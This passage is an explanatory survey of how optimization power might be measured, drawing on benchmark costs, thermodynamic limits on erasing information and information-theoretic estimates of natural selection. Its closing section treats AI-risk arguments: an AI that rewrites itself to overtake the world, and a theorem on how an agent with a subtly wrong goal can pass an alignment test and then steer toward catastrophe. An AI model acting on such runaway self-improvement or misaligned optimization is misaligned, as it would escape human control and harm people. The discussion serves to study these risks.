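Chollet's paper also introduced ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a system can work out a new rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests and reports scores together with costs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original version at $0.52 per task, one of the verified results covered in the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

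Even when a score is reported with its cost, it depends on what counts as part of the system. ARC-AGI-3, a newer version, puts systems in interactive environments whose rules they have to discover. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

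The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models because the standard harness is the same for all of them. The 99.9% figure describes the model and OpenAI's features together, so it is more relevant to someone who plans to use both. Designing those features was prior optimization in Yudkowsky's sense, but the price of running the test doesn't show how much of it there was.

### Why there is no exchange rate

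A single measure of efficiency would have to convert computation, data, time and prior knowledge into one unit, but the conversion rate varies from problem to problem. For example, one bit of prior knowledge might tell a searcher which half of the options contains the one they want, but how much computation that saves depends on the problem.

| Problem | Average tests without the bit | Tests saved by the bit |
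|---|---|---|
| Prize hidden in one of 1,024 boxes | 512.5 | 256 |
| Prize hidden in one of 1,048,576 boxes | 524,288.5 | 262,144 |
| One of 1,024 numbers, if every test halves the possibilities | 10 | 1 |

The bit is worth 256 tests in the first problem and one in the last. Averaging these rates would require choosing weights for the problems, so cost has the same difficulty that the no free lunch theorem raised for performance.

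Money is an imperfect common unit for the resources a system uses, because prices differ between buyers and change over time. If a system's computing bill halves only because electricity got cheaper, the system hasn't become better at searching. Some inputs also have no clear price, such as knowledge a programmer built into the system without noticing.

Costs shared across tasks, such as training, also make systems harder to rank. Suppose one system costs $1 million to train and $0.50 per task to run, while another needs no training but costs $5 per task. The second is cheaper up to about 222,000 tasks, after which the first is cheaper. Their ranking by cost therefore depends on how many tasks people give them, even though neither system's abilities change.

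If one system does at least as well as another on every problem and uses no more of any resource, it is at least as efficient however the problems and resources are weighted. Most pairs of systems don't meet this condition. For those pairs, publishing the score on each problem and the amount of each resource used lets readers apply their own weights.

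## What optimization costs in energy

Whoever measures optimization power chooses the weights for combining computation, data and time. Energy seems to avoid this choice, because a joule is the same for everyone and physics already links energy to bits. If each bit of optimization power required some minimum amount of energy, measuring a system's electricity use would give an upper limit on how much it had optimized, regardless of anyone's view of its goals.

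### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information releases heat. Suppose a memory holds 0 or 1 with equal probability, and someone resets it to 0 without looking. Its entropy drops from one bit to zero. In physical units one bit is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this means absorbing at least

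Q = kT ln 2

of heat, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K (roughly room temperature). If the reset succeeds only with probability p, some entropy stays in the memory and the minimum drops to kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, give a full account of an experiment they first reported in 2012. A laser switching rapidly between two points about a micrometre apart created two wells for a glass bead in water. The left well stood for 0 and the right well for 1. At first, the barrier between the wells was over 8 kT high, enough to keep the bead in place for about 3,000 seconds. The experimenters lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again. They ran each version a few hundred times and used the bead's movements to calculate the heat.

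Slower pushes released less heat. The average was about 0.72 kT plus an amount inversely proportional to the duration, so very slow erasure would approach 0.72 kT, close to Landauer's minimum of 0.69 kT. These averages include only runs that ended in the correct well, which was at least 95% of them in the fitted data. In one 40-second version, only about 80% of runs succeeded, and the average over all runs, including failures, was 0.26 kT, still above the lower limit of 0.19 kT at that success rate. Landauer's limit applies only to averages, and some individual runs released less heat than the limit because random thermal motion helped the bead across.

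### What a measurement can buy

An engine that Leo Szilard proposed in 1929 does the reverse and turns information into work:

1. A box at temperature T contains a single gas molecule.
2. Someone slides a partition into the middle of the box.
3. They measure which half the molecule is in.
4. They attach a weight so that the molecule lifts it by pushing the partition into the empty half. The pressure at volume V is kT/V, so a slow expansion to twice the volume does kT ln 2 of work.
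5. The surroundings replace this energy with heat, and the box is back where it started.

The engine turns heat from a single source entirely into work, which would break the second law if nothing else changed. But the person now has a one-bit record of where the molecule was, and has to erase it before reusing the memory. Erasing it takes at least kT ln 2 of work, so the full cycle can't produce any net work. As *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) explains, Charles Bennett showed that the measurement itself can in principle be done without work.

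Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, derived a general limit on the average work W that a controller can extract at a constant temperature:

W ≤ −ΔF + kT × I.

F is the free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work at that temperature, and ΔF is its change. I is the mutual information between the system and the measurement, in nats. In Szilard's engine, ΔF is zero and I is ln 2. If the measurement is wrong one time in four, I falls to 0.13 nats, so the engine can deliver at most 0.13 kT of work per cycle on average. The extra term plays the same role as mutual information in Touchette and Lloyd's limit on control.

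Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, built a device of this kind. They pinned a pair of 287-nanometre beads to a glass surface so that it could only rotate, and used electric fields to create the equivalent of a spiral staircase. Thermal motion made the beads jump between steps, usually downwards. A camera recorded their angle every 44 milliseconds. Only if the beads had moved into a chosen region did a computer switch the field, so that they would tend to settle one step higher.

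The beads were in the chosen region 5.9% of the time, so each measurement provided 0.22 nats on average. When the computer responded within 1.1 milliseconds, the beads gained 0.062 kT more free energy per cycle than the work done on them, which is 28% of the 0.22 kT maximum possible from that information. With long delays, the measurement was out of date and the beads went down the stairs instead.

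The second law still holds because the camera and computer used energy. A computer that draws 100 watts uses 4.4 joules in 44 milliseconds, roughly 10²² times the energy the beads gained.

### When a bit of optimization costs a bit of heat

Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions are equally likely, forcing the switch into the good one achieves 1 bit of optimization and removes 1 bit of entropy, so it releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. The two amounts are equal here, but small changes to the example make them differ.

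| What happens | Score in bits | Minimum heat, in units of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both positions are equally likely, and someone forces the switch into the good one | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but they force it into the bad one | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody touches the switch, and it happens to be in the good position | 1 | 0 |
| Someone knows the switch is in the bad position and moves it, but the baseline gives each position a half | 1 | 0 |
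| The switch is in the bad position 1,023 times in 1,024, and someone forces it into the good one without looking | 10 | 0.011 |
| Two switches always match, and separate devices force both into the good position | 1 | 2 |

The score depends on how probable a good outcome was under the baseline, while the minimum heat depends on how much physical uncertainty the process removes, whether or not the result is good. The score and the uncertainty removed can be equal. For example, both are log₂ N bits if there are N equally likely states, the baseline reflects this, and the process always ends in the single best state.

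Reaching 0.011 in the fifth row requires a device designed for a switch that is almost always in the bad position. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, give the cost of using a device on the wrong distribution. If the device wastes least when the starting distribution is q₀, but the actual distribution is p₀, it produces extra entropy of

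KL(p₀‖q₀) − KL(p_f‖q_f),

where p_f and q_f are the corresponding final distributions. This is called the mismatch cost. A perfect eraser for equally likely positions has a mismatch cost of 0.989 bits on this switch, so it releases a full kT ln 2. In the last row, each device would be ideal if its switch were the only one. But the pair contains only 1 bit of entropy, and the devices release 2 bits' worth of heat because neither uses the fact that the switches match.

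Someone can also look at the switch and flip it only if necessary. This needn't release any heat at the time, because the uncertainty moves from the switch to the record of what they saw. Erasing the record is what releases heat. The same applies to any controller. If its best blind action succeeds with probability b, it needs log₂(1/b) bits of information to succeed every time. If it has to erase those bits before the next task, and can't undo the measurement or extract work from it, it releases at least kT ln(1/b) of heat per task. This is the strongest link between optimization and heat, but it covers only the part of success that depends on measurement, so it sets no minimum for a bottle cap, which works without measuring anything.

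### Heat that nobody cares about

Yudkowsky claims in *Measuring Optimization Power* that the second law of thermodynamics would rule out optimization if people cared about every physical variable. This is true on average. The physical laws of a closed system only rearrange its complete microscopic states, so if all of those states are equally likely and someone ranks every one of them, no process can improve the average rank. But the claim is too strong for a system in a known state. The second law doesn't forbid moving such a system from one definite state to a better one, because the move removes no entropy.

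When preferences ignore most variables, a process can also move a very large amount of entropy for a tiny score. Freezing a kilogram of water moves about 1.3 × 10²⁶ bits of entropy into the surroundings. If someone cares only whether there is ice by evening, and the baseline probability of ice is one half, making the ice scores 1 bit. Freezing two kilograms doubles the entropy, but the score is still 1 bit.

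A physical process can also reach an improbable outcome without anyone supplying energy. A ball that rolls to the lowest of a valley's 1,024 positions scores 10 bits, but the heat it releases depends on its weight and how far it falls. A one-gram ball that drops one centimetre releases about 10⁻⁴ joules, or 3 × 10¹⁶ times kT ln 2. If the valley is twice as deep, the ball releases twice as much heat but still scores 10 bits.

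### Searching without erasing

Landauer thought that most real computations would have to erase information at many of their steps. In 1973, Bennett showed that a computer can avoid this by recording every step, copying the answer, and then running backwards to clear the record. In principle, a search through 1,024 designs could therefore find the best one and score 10 bits without erasing any of its intermediate results.

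This has drawbacks, as *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) explains. In Bennett's original method, the memory for the record can grow in proportion to the number of steps. A computer that uses no energy to push the calculation forward drifts randomly between steps, so a million-step calculation takes on the order of a trillion moves. The computer also generally has to keep the original input in memory, because many inputs can give the same answer. If it later overwrites the input, that erasure uses energy.

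The minimum energy a computation needs depends on what the computer erases rather than on how good its answer is. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, calculated the minimum heat released by fitting a line through the origin when the computer keeps only the slope. This minimum is kT ln 2 multiplied by the difference between the entropy of the data and the entropy of the slope. It depends mostly on the number of data points, so an exact fit to 1,000 points has a far lower minimum than 100 steps of gradient descent that each use 64 new points, even if both find equally good slopes. Less noisy data take less energy to erase, although they also tend to give a better fit.

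Landauer's heat isn't necessarily wasted either. If someone erases a bit by slowly compressing a one-molecule gas into half of its container, they can get the work back later by letting the gas expand slowly. The entropy production, meaning the heat released beyond Landauer's limit, can't be recovered. Condon and colleagues show that entropy production depends on how a circuit is arranged. To check whether n random bits are all 1, a circuit can combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Its entropy production grows at least in proportion to n. A circuit that combines the running result with one new bit at a time can keep its entropy production below a fixed limit for any n, but it takes about n steps instead of log₂ n.

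### Speed, accuracy and real machines

Wolpert and colleagues call Landauer's bound "almost useless" for analysing real computers, because it assumes that any physical process is available. Real computers have to finish in a limited time, repeat the same clocked process, and work through separate components. Stochastic thermodynamics, which studies small systems far from equilibrium, provides stricter limits. One concerns speed:

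entropy production ≥ (Σ|p₀(x) − p_τ(x)|)² / 2A.

Here p₀ and p_τ are the probabilities of each state x at the start and end, and A is the average number of jumps between physical states during the process. Entropy production is in units of k. For the erasure of a random bit, the sum is 1. If the process has time for only two jumps on average, it wastes at least 0.25 kT on top of Landauer's minimum. With 20 jumps, this lower bound falls to 0.025 kT.

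Accuracy also limits how little entropy a steady process can produce. Entropy production is at least twice the square of a current's average divided by its variance, where a current is a net flow, such as a molecular motor's forward steps minus its backward steps. If a motor averages 100 steps with a standard deviation of 10, it must release at least 200 kT of heat. Halving the standard deviation while keeping the same average raises this minimum to 800 kT.

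Living cells also use energy to improve accuracy. When they make proteins, they misread the genetic code only about once in 10,000 times, an error rate too low for any single reversible step to achieve. John Hopfield explained this by kinetic proofreading, in which the cell uses energy to drive irreversible steps that give it further chances to reject a wrong molecule. Cells also need energy to measure the concentration of a chemical around them, and they need more energy to learn more about their surroundings.

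Ribosomes, which assemble proteins, come within about a factor of ten of Landauer's bound, according to Wolpert and colleagues, while artificial computers are several orders of magnitude above it. Condon and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. At 300 K, this would be enough to erase about 6 × 10³⁸ bits if each erasure used only the minimum energy Landauer's bound allows. The energy used therefore limits how many bits a machine can erase, not how much it can optimize, and real machines operate far below that limit.

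### Cognitive work

*Cognitive Work and AI Safety*, an essay from December 2024, proposes a closer connection between thermodynamics and optimization. It defines cognitive work as directed changes in the world's information content that are unlikely to happen by chance. Its main analogy compares a trained AI model to a boulder on a hillside. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) give it the capacity to do cognitive work, just as the boulder's position gives it the capacity to do physical work. The essay suggests that large concentrations of this capacity could be dangerous, like the high temperatures and pressures inside a reactor.

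One commenter found the analogy between optimization and work superficial, because work is a useful concept in physics only because of the laws of thermodynamics. People can copy an algorithm, and a password can unlock a huge amount of optimization, so it's unclear how anyone would keep track of it. The commenter also imagined a model trained on labels from a secure random-number generator. Training would involve as much optimization as it does for a useful model, but the resulting model would be worthless.

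The essay's author replied that the missing laws are those of information theory. Suppose someone has no idea which of four answers to a chemistry question is right, and a model's reply convinces them that two are wrong. Their uncertainty drops from 2 bits to 1, but it would drop just as much if one of the rejected answers were correct. The author acknowledges that a model knows only an approximation of the truth, so a measure of useful work would still need a target.

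Another comment claims that cognitive work is literally physical work, because training lowers entropy and so requires a minimum amount of energy. But the minimum set by Landauer's principle doesn't depend on whether the weights are useful. Writing a gigabyte of specified data over unknown data takes at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules at 300 K, whether the new data are a trained model or gibberish.

When asked how to measure cognitive work, the author said they had no coherent answer yet. They suggested following thermodynamics, where we can calculate the work a system does from its heat transfer and its change in internal energy. That calculation relies on conservation of energy, and nobody in the discussion identified a conserved quantity that could play the same role for cognitive work.

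## How much optimization has natural selection done?

Since 1961, biologists have expressed the effects of natural selection in bits. Their figures range from a fraction of a bit per generation to hundreds of bits. Natural selection is also a standard example of optimization, although biologists disagree about whether it maximizes anything.

### What selection increases

In 1930, the geneticist R. A. Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Variance is never negative, so many readers took this to mean that average fitness always rises. In 1972, George Price argued that Fisher meant only the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes directly, with the environment and each gene's effects held constant.

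Price's own equation separates the parts. Let w be an organism's number of offspring, w̄ the average of w, z any trait, and Δz the difference in that trait between an organism's offspring and the organism itself. From one generation to the next, the average trait changes by

Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

If the trait is fitness itself, the first term is the variance in fitness divided by w̄. Suppose half of the bacteria in a dish leave one offspring each and the other half leave three, so the average is 2 and the variance is 1. If offspring inherit their parent's fitness, the average rises by 0.5. But if crowding then lowers every bacterium's number of offspring by 0.5, the second term is −0.5 and the average stays at 2. The equation is an identity that holds even when survival is pure luck, so it can't establish that selection optimizes.

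Selection can even lower average fitness when an organism's success depends on what the others do. Suppose a share p of yeast cells release an enzyme that digests sugar for every cell nearby. A cell that releases it leaves 1 + 3p offspring, and a cell that doesn't leaves 2 + 3p. The cells that don't release it always leave more offspring, so they take over, and average fitness falls from 4 to 2 as p falls from 1 to 0. Selection can also fail to spread a beneficial variant. In a large population, a new variant that gives its carriers 1% more offspring still dies out by chance (genetic drift) about 98% of the time.

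The biologist Alan Grafen defends a version of fitness maximization that is consistent with these cases. He links changes in gene frequencies to a problem in which each individual maximizes its own fitness, including its effects on relatives. If every individual is already doing the best it can with its available options, selection produces no expected change in gene frequencies, and no variant among those options can spread. The yeast cells that don't release the enzyme are in this position, though all would be better off if every cell released it. But Grafen's result doesn't guarantee that a population will reach this state. For example, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant resist malaria, but they can't pass this combination on to all their children.

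Natural selection optimizes in a limited sense, by favouring variants that leave more offspring under present conditions. Calculations of this optimization in bits usually assume that those conditions stay the same.

### The cost of replacing a gene

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would arise by chance. He found that this information accumulates in proportion to the substitutional load, which is the loss of fitness while a better gene variant replaces a worse one.

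The simplest case is an organism with one copy of each gene. If a variant has an advantage s and a frequency p, its frequency grows at the rate sp(1 − p). Meanwhile, the population's average growth rate is s(1 − p) below that of the variant's carriers. Adding up this shortfall until the variant has taken over gives

∫ s(1 − p) dt = ∫ dp/p = ln(1/p₀),

where p₀ is the starting frequency. The advantage s cancels out, so a slow replacement has the same total cost as a fast one. Without selection, the variant would take over with probability p₀, so its success is worth log₂(1/p₀) bits. Dividing the bits by the cost gives 1/ln 2, or 1.44 bits per unit of load.

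For example, a variant that starts in one organism in 1,024 gains 10 bits by replacing the alternatives, and the genetic load over the whole replacement adds up to 6.9. Kimura used a load of 0.199 per generation, which he derived by assuming that evolution keeps the total genetic load as low as possible. This gives 0.29 bits per generation, so the replacement would take about 35 generations. He estimated that higher animals had accumulated on the order of 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. His estimate is right for one generation a year, which gives 1.4 × 10⁸ bits, but a ten-year generation would give a tenth as much.

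### A speed limit and a size limit

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) restates a limit he first published in 1995 on how fast a species can gain "genetic information in the phenotype", which measures how narrowly its observable traits cluster. A species gains one bit if it goes from an equal mixture of blue and brown eyes to all blue, or if the spread of its body weights halves from ±10 kg to ±5 kg. If each pair has N offspring on average, the long-term gain is at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, because only two of the N can survive in a stable population. The limit is therefore about 1 bit per generation with four offspring and 3 bits with sixteen.

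The words "long-term" are essential because a single halving can gain more than one bit. Suppose half a population has one form and the other half is spread evenly over 1,024 other forms, so the entropy is 6 bits. If the second half dies, the entropy drops to zero, a gain of 6 bits. But an asexual population without mutation that starts evenly spread over all forms can't gain more than one bit per halving. Worden concludes that the human brain has acquired very little new design information in the past 2 million years. At 1 bit per generation and 20 years per generation, the maximum would be 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes.

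In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky combined this kind of limit with the rule "one mutation, one death". A harmful mutation that rarely kills its carriers spreads further before selection removes it, so every harmful mutation eventually causes about one death. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 10⁸ per generation. Yudkowsky inferred that one bit of selection could protect at most 10⁸ bases, or 25 megabytes, out of the 3 billion in the human genome.

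Yudkowsky's own simulation then failed to show this limit, and he withdrew the calculation. LessWrong's summary explains that one death can remove many mutations at once. Suppose genomes carry M harmful mutations on average, and mating mixes them at random. The number per genome then varies by about √M, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by roughly √M. A genome of 3 billion bases picks up about 30 new errors per generation. Selection can balance these once √M is about 30, or M is about 900. The amount of information selection can protect therefore grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky still thought about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

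### What recombination adds

The same spread between genomes allows fast gains. In 1999, the physicist David MacKay published a model in which a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles every generation, and only the fitter half survives.

A genome of G random bits has G/2 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2. The top half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the top half gains about 0.4√G good bits in one round of selection. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genomes and restores much of the variation for the next round. The first round gains 40 good bits if G is 10,000 and 4,000 if G is 10⁸. Worden leaves out the constant and gives up to 10⁴ for humans. If the population is large enough not to lose good bits by chance, every bit is good after about 2.5√G generations.

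Without recombination, mutation is the only source of new variation. If each child has m changed bits and a fraction f of the bits is already good, selection gains about √m good bits per generation. But the mutations lose about (2f − 1)m, because they turn more good bits bad than bad bits good. With three quarters of the bits good, the net gain is largest at one mutation per child, where it is about half a good bit. MacKay finds that mutation alone can gain up to roughly 1 bit per generation.

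MacKay's model assumes that fitness is a sum, but only the ranking determines who survives, so the same organisms would survive if each good bit instead multiplied fitness by the same factor. This weakens Worden's objection that a sum is absurd because a chain of chemical reactions works only if every enzyme in it works, which makes fitness more like a product. His objection is stronger when a change helps only in combination with others, as in protein folding. He also points out that discovering a good variant takes many generations, whereas MacKay's random population already contains good versions of nearly every bit.

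Another of his objections, that G levels of fitness can encode only about log₂ G bits of information about the phenotype, assumes that all levels are equally likely. If the baseline is random genomes instead, the top level represents G bits, because only one random genome in 2^G has every bit good.

### Gaining information and keeping it

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) use KL divergence to measure how far selection moves a population from what mutation and drift alone would produce. They apply it to the frequencies of all genotypes in the population, to one randomly chosen genotype, and to that genotype's observable traits. The divergence cannot increase from one level to the next.

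Their bound on the gain in population-level information per generation is

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩.

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 when selection affects the choice of both parents. The cost C is the average of w log₂ w, where w is an organism's fitness relative to the population average, and ⟨C⟩ is its expected value. If half the organisms leave no offspring and the rest leave twice the average, C is 1 bit. Each choice of a parent can depart from a neutral choice by C bits, and a generation involves kN such choices. The bound follows because the final population can't contain more information than all the choices together.

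Hledík and colleagues show why Kimura and Worden arrived at much lower limits. Suppose one organism out of 100 carries a new variant. If only that organism may reproduce, the variant takes over immediately. The gain and the cost are both log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so each unit of cost gains one bit. With very weak selection, each unit of cost can gain up to N bits, where N is the population size, here 100. Under strong selection, most of the cost comes from making the variant spread quickly, which doesn't increase the final gain.

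For humans, the researchers consider an effective population of 10⁴, k = 2 and a cost of 0.03 bits. This gives a bound of 600 bits per generation, enough to specify 6 × 10⁸ bits, or 10% of the genome, in a million generations. They equate this cost with a fitness variance of 0.018, but their formula for weak selection gives about 0.04. They think information is unlikely to have accumulated this fast, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

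The 600-bit limit is about 2,000 times Kimura's 0.29 bits, because the factor kN raises the limit 20,000-fold but the assumed cost is only about a tenth of his.

Selection must also counter mutation to keep the information already in the genome. Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagines a prisoner, Alice, who sends messages by breeding fruit flies. After many generations, Bob catches one fly and reads its genome. The most information Alice can send this way is the most that selection can maintain.

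If every fly carries the same short genome of L bits and each bit mutates with probability u, a fraction e^(−Lu) of the offspring have no errors. Alice breeds from half of the flies, so that fraction must be at least one half, which limits L to ln 2/u, or 693 bits when u = 0.001. With recombination, a very long genome can hold about 0.115/u² bits, or 115,000 for the same u, even though each bit is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Without recombination, the limit is on the order of log N/u. The flies also can't carry more information than Alice puts into her choices. *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* (Krakauer, 2011) states a similar principle for nature, that organisms can't exceed the complexity of their selective environment.

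Hledík and colleagues found that weak selection also maintains the most information per unit of cost. At a single site with two variants, where both selection and mutation are weak, selection of strength s shifts the better variant's frequency from 1/2 by about Ns/2, which amounts to N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits. With mutation rate μ, the cost per generation is about Nμs²/(2 ln 2), so the ratio of information to cost is N/μ. Under strong selection, this ratio is only ln 2/μ.

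They tested this in a simulated population of 40 organisms with 1,000 sites, a mutation rate of 0.0005 and free recombination. Selection maintained 88 bits at a cost of only 0.0012 bits per generation. Each site held 0.088 bits, which corresponds to the better variant being present about 67% of the time instead of 50%. The researchers have no general bound on how much information selection can maintain at a given cost.

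### Why the figures differ

Selection protects at least 7% of the DNA sites in the human genome, and counting them gives an estimate of about 49 megabytes that doesn't seem to depend on these models. But *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows that this method can fail badly when the effect of each site depends on all the others. In a standard model of this kind, a genome of 5 million bases reaches a local peak after only about 17 beneficial mutations. Any single change then lowers fitness, so the method counts all 5 million bases as protected, or 10 million bits, although selection changed almost none of them.

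They propose log₂(Ω/Q) as a close approximation to the information, where Ω is the number of possible types and Q is the number at least as fit as the one observed. This equals Yudkowsky's measure when all types are equally likely. The genome at the local peak is fitter than its 15 million neighbours, whose fitnesses are unrelated to one another. It is therefore about as good as the best of 15 million random genomes, and scores roughly 25 bits rather than 10 million.

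MacKay's model shows how much the choice of measure matters even when everyone agrees on the facts. The table uses a genome of 10,000 random bits and generations of 1,000 organisms.

| What the bits measure | After one generation | When every bit is good, after about 250 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Good bits gained (MacKay) | 40 | 5,000 |
| Score of a typical genome (Peck and Waxman) | 2.2 | 10,000 |
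| Divergence of one genome from neutrality (Hledík and colleagues) | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| Worden's limit on the total gain | 1 | 250 |
| Hledík and colleagues' limit on the total gain | 2,000 | 500,000 |

MacKay measures a gain in utility, counting each good bit as one unit. Peck and Waxman measure how improbable a genome at least as fit would be, while Hledík and colleagues measure the difference selection makes. Worden's measure is closest to the cybernetic view of optimization as a reduction in variety. Watkins's channel capacity is the breeder's empowerment, since it measures how many distinguishable results her choices could produce.

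The two measures also use different baselines. Peck and Waxman compare an organism with all possible types, most of which may never have existed. Hledík and colleagues compare it with what the same population would have become without selection. If that population starts out well adapted and has had little time to mutate, its organisms can score thousands of bits on the first measure and almost none on the second.

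## Can arguments about AI risk rest on one quantity of optimization power?

Several arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous treat optimization power as a single quantity that grows as systems improve. Some require a unit, so that it makes sense to call one system twice as powerful as another. Others require only a way to rank systems by power, or only a claim about what happens as power grows without bound. The lack of an agreed measure matters less for arguments with weaker requirements.

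### Self-improvement and the shape of growth

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky thought people should plot "optimization power in" against "optimized product out" instead of progress against time. Here, optimization power means the effort put into improving something, not the improbability of the result.

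Yudkowsky argued that natural selection and human brains improved other things while staying roughly constant themselves, whereas an AI that rewrites its own design feeds its output back into its input. A bond that pays $10 a year returns $30 in three years if the owner spends the interest, but the investment grows exponentially if the owner reinvests it. In general, this feedback changes y = f(t) into dy/dt = f(y). Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could describe a real AI by solving such an equation. He still concluded that self-improvement would either stall or explode, because progress at a human pace would need exactly the right diminishing returns.

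Suppose dy/dt = yᵃ and y starts at 1. If a is 2, then y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. If a is 1, y grows exponentially. If a is ½, then y = (1 + t/2)², which neither stalls nor explodes. The range of outcomes between stalling and exploding is therefore wider than Yudkowsky's conclusion suggests, unless we know how many years one unit of t lasts.

The shape of the curve also depends on the scale. Exponential growth in y becomes a straight line if we measure ln y instead, so we can't say whether progress is accelerating without choosing a scale for y. But the date on which a system passes a particular milestone is the same on every scale. We therefore need only dates and an ordering of capabilities to state the claim that an AI could go from matching one chip designer to outperforming the whole industry within a week.

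Hanson objected that Yudkowsky relied on new, untested abstractions. Hanson tried to test them against history. He thought they implied that writing and science caused the great accelerations in human growth, but writing seemed to result from farming rather than cause it. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't meant to make such predictions. In his own account, the speed of optimization already depended on three quantities rather than one: how good the nearby options were, how many resources went into the search, and how efficiently the optimizer used them.

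Hanson also compared the argument to a business plan that sorts models of future demand into slow and fast and asks investors to bet on the fast ones. The fact that many models explode is weak evidence of how often real systems do. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools for improving its own tools and demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, so evolution had found no sharply diminishing returns. Hanson thought one such ratio was far too little evidence. He seems right about the probability of an explosion, though his examples don't rule one out.

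In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed a similar idea as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is again an input, the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence I, and recalcitrance is constant, then dI/dt = cI and intelligence grows exponentially. If intelligence is instead measured as ln I, the same system improves at a constant rate, so recalcitrance on this scale must be growing as fast as the effort.

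Bostrom's ratio needs a unit of intelligence before anyone can say whether recalcitrance is rising. It also needs an independent estimate of recalcitrance, because if people calculate recalcitrance by dividing effort by progress, the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing.

### A wrong goal at unlimited power

Another argument is that stronger optimization of a wrong goal does more harm. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove an exact version. Researchers train an agent until its value function g passes a test of similarity to the human value function f, and then let it optimize the world. The starting distribution p gives every state of the world some chance. An agent with power k turns it into a new distribution, Ω_k(g, p), that meets four conditions:

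- When k is 0, the distribution is still p.
- The expected value of g never falls as k increases.
- As k grows without limit, the probability that g exceeds any given level below its maximum approaches 1.
- The expected value of g approaches its maximum.

The last two are equivalent when values are bounded. The Boltzmann optimizer is one process that meets all four. It gives each state x a probability proportional to p(x)e^(kg(x)).

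Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction.

| Final state | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent's values are wrong in only one state, the crash. Cross and colleagues call a goal catastrophic if optimizing it drives expected human value to its minimum as k grows, for every optimizer and every starting distribution. Suppose their test allows disagreement on a share β of the states, and that people consider no state perfect (a value of 1) and aren't indifferent between all states. Then a catastrophic goal can pass the test if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of states.

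The proof constructs a goal that matches human values except in the worst state, which it gives a value of 1, and every optimizer ends up there. If β is below the threshold, the test allows no disagreement. The threshold is 1/4 at this junction, but about one in a million with 20 switches. When people consider some states perfect, a catastrophic goal must also give each of those states a lower value, so it must differ from human values in more states. With 100 perfect states out of 1,000, the threshold is 10.1% if human values have at least three levels.

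The theorem doesn't require a unit of power. If h is any increasing function with h(0) = 0 that grows without limit, then the new optimizer Ω′_k = Ω_h(k) also meets all four conditions, because it leaves p unchanged at zero, never lowers the expected value of g as k rises, and has the same limits. With h(k) = k², a system at 10 on the new scale behaves like one at 100 on the old scale, but the same goals are catastrophic on both scales.

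In the theorem, k only orders the settings of one optimizer, so the theorem doesn't need an ordering of different systems. Another process that meets the conditions puts all the probability on a single best state whenever k is above zero, so it behaves the same at k = 0.001 as at k = 1,000.

A result about the limit can't show when the harm begins. The table shows the results of applying the Boltzmann optimizer to the junction with two starting distributions. In the second distribution, the crash has a 1% chance and the other three states have 33% each.

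| k | Expected human value, equal chances at first | Expected human value, crash unlikely at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
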